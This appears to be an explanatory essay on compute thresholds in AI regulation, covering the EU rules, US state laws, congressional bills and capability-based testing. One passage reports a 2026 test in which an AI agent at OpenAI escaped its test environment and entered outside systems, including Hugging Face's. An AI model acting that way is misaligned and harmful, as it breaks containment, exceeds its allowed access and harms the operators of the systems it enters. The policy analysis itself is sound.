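Sara Hooker wrote the main critique of compute thresholds as head of Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarizes it for policymakers. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. In two years, the best score on a public ranking of open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent. Small models also began to beat much larger ones, as when Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon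 180B, with 180 billion.

That example overstates the point because it compares parameter counts, not training compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the six-FLOP rule, Falcon took about five times as much compute, not 22 times. It still did worse, so the objection is weaker but still valid.

DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger case, because it beat the original GPT-4 on common tests with only a third of the training compute that triggers the European presumption. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability only gradually, so regulators have time to adjust the threshold, though it isn't obvious to them whether it should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a smaller run can produce the same abilities. But regulators would also have reason to raise it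 if cheaper computing meant that the rules burdened ever smaller companies, or if evidence showed that the models already covered are safe.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws predict how well a model will continue a text, but performance on particular tasks is often less predictable. A regulator worried about biological weapons would learn more from a test of biological knowledge than from a total in FLOP. This is a good reason not to base safeguards on compute alone, and Heim and Koessler don't propose doing so. The objection matters less if regulators use compute only to select models for such tests.

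The Commission has since addressed some of Hooker's other criticisms. In 2024 no law explained how to count operations when a developer combines several models or trains on synthetic data, but the Commission's guidelines now do. The total still excludes computation that a model uses while answering, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it.

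The hardest case for the Act is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a company has a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the company keeps the better half. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on that half and 9 trillion tokens from other sources, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, because the teacher's own training doesn't count.

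Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the same strategy and notes that such a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation among the ways to keep a model below a threshold. Fenwick doubts that the strategy would work in Europe, where a model can also qualify through its test results. If one company makes both models, the Commission might treat them as a single model, since its guidelines define a model broadly and mention distillation as a reason for the broad definition.

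The compute threshold can still give the Commission early warning in this example, because the teacher is far above it. If the teacher's developer sells it in Europe, the Commission learns early that a model with such abilities exists. The Commission gets no such notice if another company makes the student, or if the teacher's developer keeps the teacher off the European market. It would then have to discover the student's abilities through tests, complaints or its scientific panel, possibly after anyone could download the model.

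## The American threshold for AI models

The American threshold for AI models is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. President Biden introduced it in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order, but three states have since adopted the same number, and the main bills in Congress use it too. Lawmakers have also added tests of company size. A federal program launched in 2026 selects models by their abilities rather than by computing power.

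### The executive order of 2023

Biden's order required companies to report on their largest models and left the exact criteria to the Commerce Department. According to the Federal Register (2023), until the department set them, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model.

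The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a model that could help with cyberattacks. Until officials specified which models qualified, the order presumed that a model had this potential if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and ran on a large enough cluster.

No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order. GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, and the cluster that trained it would have needed about 15 months to reach 10^26. Unlike the European threshold, the American one therefore applied only to later models. Colossus 2 could now finish a run of that size in two and a half days at a third of its peak speed.

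The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model need not be large to help someone design a dangerous virus. It covered models that already existed or soon would. EvolutionaryScale, a company that develops AI for biology, announced in 2024 that training its protein model ESM3 had taken more than 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The state laws that followed did not replace the biological threshold. They cover only models that developers train on broad data for general use, so a model that works only with proteins falls outside them, however much computation its training takes.

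### Three state laws

California's legislature first used the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but required much less of developers.

According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers a model if its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output that suits many tasks, and used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain would therefore cross the threshold if the developer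 used another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anyone who has trained such a model must publish a report when releasing a new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to ZwillGen (2025). Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the definition includes help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control.

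New York's RAISE Act started out quite different. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more operations. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since then, the same sum bought about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026.

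The original law also covered distillation, which the European threshold largely misses. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it applied to a smaller model trained on a larger one's output if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 price, that amount bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model in the earlier example, which took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would have cost less than $2 million and escaped this rule too.

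Hochul had signed the law on condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed a new version that closely follows California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). It applies to general-purpose models above 10^26 operations and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and large developers will help pay for the state's oversight.

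Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, which is modeled largely on the other two laws and uses the same computing threshold. It is the first of the three to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027. The requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

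Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate throughout the country. Levi and colleagues instead see an emerging patchwork. The laws' thresholds are nearly the same, but their duties still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most ambitious proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for its safety duties on advanced AI.

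### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4, 2026. The draft defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, counting later modifications by the developer. But a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million in the previous year.

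Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have barred states from regulating how companies build models. The auditing rules and the broadest limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

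The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September 2026, the Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The trigger in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is again 10^26 operations, and the duties increase with the size of the company. This differs from Saxena's report that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

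| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months |

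A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of that size. The computing total includes fine-tuning and other changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so it is unclear whether a business that slightly adapts another company's 10^26 model would become a frontier developer.

A model's capabilities matter only once its developer is covered. A large developer's framework must identify the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes emergency orders, with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model for 90 days at a time after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

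Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill requires them to consider advances in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 3 in December 2026 with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. That developer would have no duties under the bill, even though its model would be as capable as one the bill covers.

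A Senate bill from the fall of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a change would require a joint resolution of Congress. The threshold could therefore be raised or lowered, though probably slowly.

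As written, the FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, but it is still in committee. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January.

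### Company size as a second test

Lawmakers added tests of company size mainly to spare small developers the cost of compliance. Revenue is also easier to verify than training compute, because companies already keep accounts and outsiders' estimates of compute can be off by a factor of three.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its June framework for federal policy. It would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending criterion would include well-funded companies that have nothing to sell yet.

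The table applies each test to five imaginary developers. "Both" means more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in total revenue, the combination that triggers the full duties in California and New York.

| Developer and its largest model | 10^26 FLOP alone | $500 million revenue alone | Both | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
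| Large AI company, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Startup with no revenue that spends $3 billion a year on research, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with little AI business, 10^24 FLOP | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small laboratory, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Anthropic resembles the hypothetical large company with a model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. By its own account, most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, so they are not "frontier models" under the American definitions, although Anthropic is one of the leading developers. The company would still have duties if a single larger model, such as Mythos, exceeded the threshold. Anthropic's own proposal would also cover most of its other models.

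A revenue test can miss dangerous models. In California and New York, the startup would have only the lighter duties. The Great American AI Act draft would have exempted it completely because it earns less than $50 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, since the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Yet a startup's model can be as dangerous as an established company's, and a startup may have fewer people working on safety and security.

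Revenue tests also lag behind a fast-growing industry. The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's test uses a monthly calculation covering the past three years, which shortens the delay.

Few people propose total revenue as the only test, because it would bring in thousands of ordinary businesses, such as the supermarket. Counting only revenue from AI would exclude most of them. Adding a size test to a compute test has the opposite problem, because it can only shorten the list of covered companies. None of these tests covers the small laboratory, however capable its model is.

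### Thresholds based on capability

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention training compute.

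A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can also choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals or utilities can fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory license.

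This approach could cover a small, efficient model that would fall below any compute threshold. But it considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The report also notes that the administration has gone beyond voluntary measures by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

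The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it published neither the document nor the measures used in the tests (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework and allegations that it could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

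Keeping the tests secret makes a high score more likely to reflect real ability, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But it also means that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies, and the public can't check whether officials treat companies alike. A compute threshold is easier to check, because anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate its training compute.

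Congress is also considering mandatory tests. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before their release, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would stop using individual models to decide when the law applies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law instead cover companies that spend above a high threshold on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argued that model thresholds depend too much on how developers currently build models, and that many of the risks come from a company's activities as a whole.

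An incident in July 2026 supports the second point. During a test at OpenAI, an AI agent used two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, to break out of its test environment and enter outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. How well a company isolates its test systems, protects against theft and treats employees who report problems affects all the models it works on, whether or not they have passed 10^26 FLOP.

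A rule for companies is also harder to avoid by changing how a model is trained. A developer can keep a model below a compute threshold by distilling it from a larger one or by stopping the run early, but neither changes the company's total spending much. The company could still move the work to another firm it controls, which is why the American bills and California's law count affiliates.

The main argument against company rules is that spending is a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is. A company with a budget of $2 billion may make only harmless image generators, while a laboratory with $50 million may release a dangerous model that anyone can download. As computing gets cheaper and training more efficient, more of the risk could come from small developers. A spending threshold also needs an accounting rule for what counts as AI development. The FRONTIER Act includes training,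 modification, security and evaluation, but a company that uses the same engineers and chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two uses.

The existing laws mix the two approaches. A company comes under the law if it has a model above 10^26 FLOP, and some duties then apply to the company itself. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to report on the risks from their internal use of frontier models, usually every three months.

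### Computation after training

Reinforcement learning counts toward the American threshold, but the computation a finished model uses to answer questions does not. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model uses 200 billion parameters per token. Writing 10 million tokens on one hard problem takes 4 × 10^18 FLOP, more than eight times the computation used to train AlexNet. The answer may be far better than the model's first attempt, but the legal total stays at 9 × 10^25. The model would remain below the threshold even if customers used another 10^26 FLOP by having it write 250 trillion tokens.

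Supporters of training thresholds can reply that extra inference works best on a model that is already good, which normally takes a lot of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and that computation counts toward the threshold. But the threshold still misses a model just below it, and so does a test of company size if the law applies that test only to companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP.

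Officials can account for inference in a capability test by letting the model write as many tokens as an attacker could afford, but they have to decide how many that is. A model might fail a hacking task with 100,000 tokens and succeed with 10 million, so a capability threshold needs to specify how much computation the model may use in the test. The right amount rises as inference gets cheaper, so a model that officials cleared in 2026 could become dangerous by 2028 without any change to its parameters.

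### Testing a model that does not exist yet

A compute threshold can apply before training begins, as the European one does, but nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained. By then the company has spent much of the money, and an attacker could already steal the parameters. A model can also cause harm during the tests, as the incident at OpenAI showed.

Developers can reduce the delay by testing the model at intervals during training or by forecasting its abilities from smaller versions, though forecasts are less reliable than tests. The June 2026 order allows for testing during training, since companies can submit models that are still in development.

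Testing every new model would overwhelm any agency, so someone also has to choose which ones to test. If developers volunteer, as under the order, the company with the most worrying model may not take part. A compute threshold is an easy way to choose, and Heim and Koessler give it that role.

The tests are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework proposed by OpenAI for spelling out how federal law would override state law in far more detail than its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors, on which the rest of the plan depends. Because measurement is difficult, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, opposes writing a single test into law. It supports the FRONTIER Act because licensed verifiers could compete and improve their methods, and the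 government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

Under the FRONTIER Act, though, only very large developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to hire such a verifier. Anthropic's framework keeps a compute threshold for now but suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.
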